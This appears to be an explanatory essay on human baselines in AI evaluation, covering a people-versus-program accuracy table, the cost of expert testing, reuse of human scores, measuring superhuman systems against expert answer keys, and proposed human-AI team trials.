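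| Accuracy (%) | People, easy | Program, easy | People, hard | Program, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds with five examples | 94.6 | 92.7 | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| New kind with one example | 95.8 | 54.4 | 70.4 | 36.7 |

The program beat people by almost 8 points on hard tasks with familiar kinds of object and lost by 34 to 41 points on the new kind. An overall average would have hidden both results. The reminders may have helped people too much, since the researchers acknowledge that some could have matched new objects to the blurred pictures without learning anything. The program was simple even for its time, so its scores don't show how well current AI would do.

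### Cost, scarce experts and newer models

These protocols are expensive. If the four-condition example had 200 tasks, with one hour allowed in the short conditions and eight in the long ones, people would need up to 3,600 hours, which would cost up to $360,000 at $100 an hour. Using 50 tasks would cut the cost to $90,000 but double the margins of error. Testing people in only two conditions, short time with a bare file and long time with a full file, would halve the cost, but nobody could then tell whether time or context had closed the gap.

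It would be cheaper to replace some of the people with simulations. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech et al., 2026) suggests training AI models to behave like human participants for early screening, but warns that such models probably understate fatigue, emotional states and the variety of real users. Simulations are therefore a poor human baseline, because fatigue is one of the main reasons a long or hurried test affects people and machines differently.

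Testers can't always find enough experts, whatever they pay. They can sometimes use work that experts have already done, as the Remote Labor Index did with freelancers' projects. That costs less and preserves the real conditions, but the professionals may have known things that aren't in the project files. Testers can also measure how a time limit affects trainees and use the result to adjust a few experts' scores. This assumes that the limit affects trainees and experts equally, which METR's findings on contractors and maintainers give good reason to doubt.

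Companies also release models faster than researchers can recruit people, but researchers can reuse the human scores when a new model comes out. If the tasks have stayed secret and the testers recorded the time limit and the materials, they can give the same tasks to the new model under the same conditions in an afternoon. Without that record, the baseline loses much of its value. Forecasting questions can't be reused once their outcomes are known, so ForecastBench has to use difficulty-adjusted scores. Human scores can also become outdated, since a baseline from programmers who worked without AI may no longer reflect how programmers work.

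### Tasks beyond human reach

An AI that is better than the people who wrote the answer key may lose marks for answers that improve on theirs. Manheim gives the example of chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, grandmasters could have judged a program's moves well enough to measure its progress. By the late 1990s they could not have, because the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programs can be rated without human judgement by playing one another, but most work has no such contest.

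Manheim gives the medical example of an AI that finds a cancer on a scan before any person can see it. Suppose that in 1,000 scans, a panel of radiologists can see 50 cancers, and the AI finds those and 10 more that nobody can see yet. If the panel's opinion is the answer key, a radiologist who agrees with the panel scores 100% and the AI scores 99%, because its 10 extra findings count as false alarms. If the answer key is what doctors find a year later, the scores are reversed.

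Expert agreement is a good check only while the experts know more than the AI. After that, testers need outcomes, such as later diagnoses, or answers that anyone can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to follow up the patients. Treatment advice is even harder to test, because doctors would reject advice that seemed wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked. Randomly assigning patients to the AI's advice could settle this, but would be hard to justify ethically when every expert thinks the advice is wrong.

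### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues think the field pays too much attention to whether AI beats people. They argue that tests of AI alone against people alone push developers towards replacing workers, and they want researchers to measure how much people achieve with AI. They would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen, then test AI in simulated teams, and reserve tests with real people for systems close to release.

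Their argument is partly about incentives, and a manager deciding whether to hand a task over completely still needs the solo comparison. But many people already use AI at work, and how people and AI perform separately doesn't predict how they will perform together. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together judged medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. But in the study of six diagnostic cases described earlier, GPT-4 did much better alone than physicians did with its help. If the researchers hadn't tested GPT-4 alone, they would have reported only that it helped physicians slightly.

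Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose a trial with four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. Each group would fix real issues from open-source software projects. Besides the quality and speed of the work, the researchers would measure how often people rightly accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the participants before and after, without AI, to see whether they had learned anything. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the results would depend on how skilled the participants were at using AI, which nobody yet measures well. The results would also depend on whether the participants already knew the code, so the trial should include some of the projects' own maintainers.
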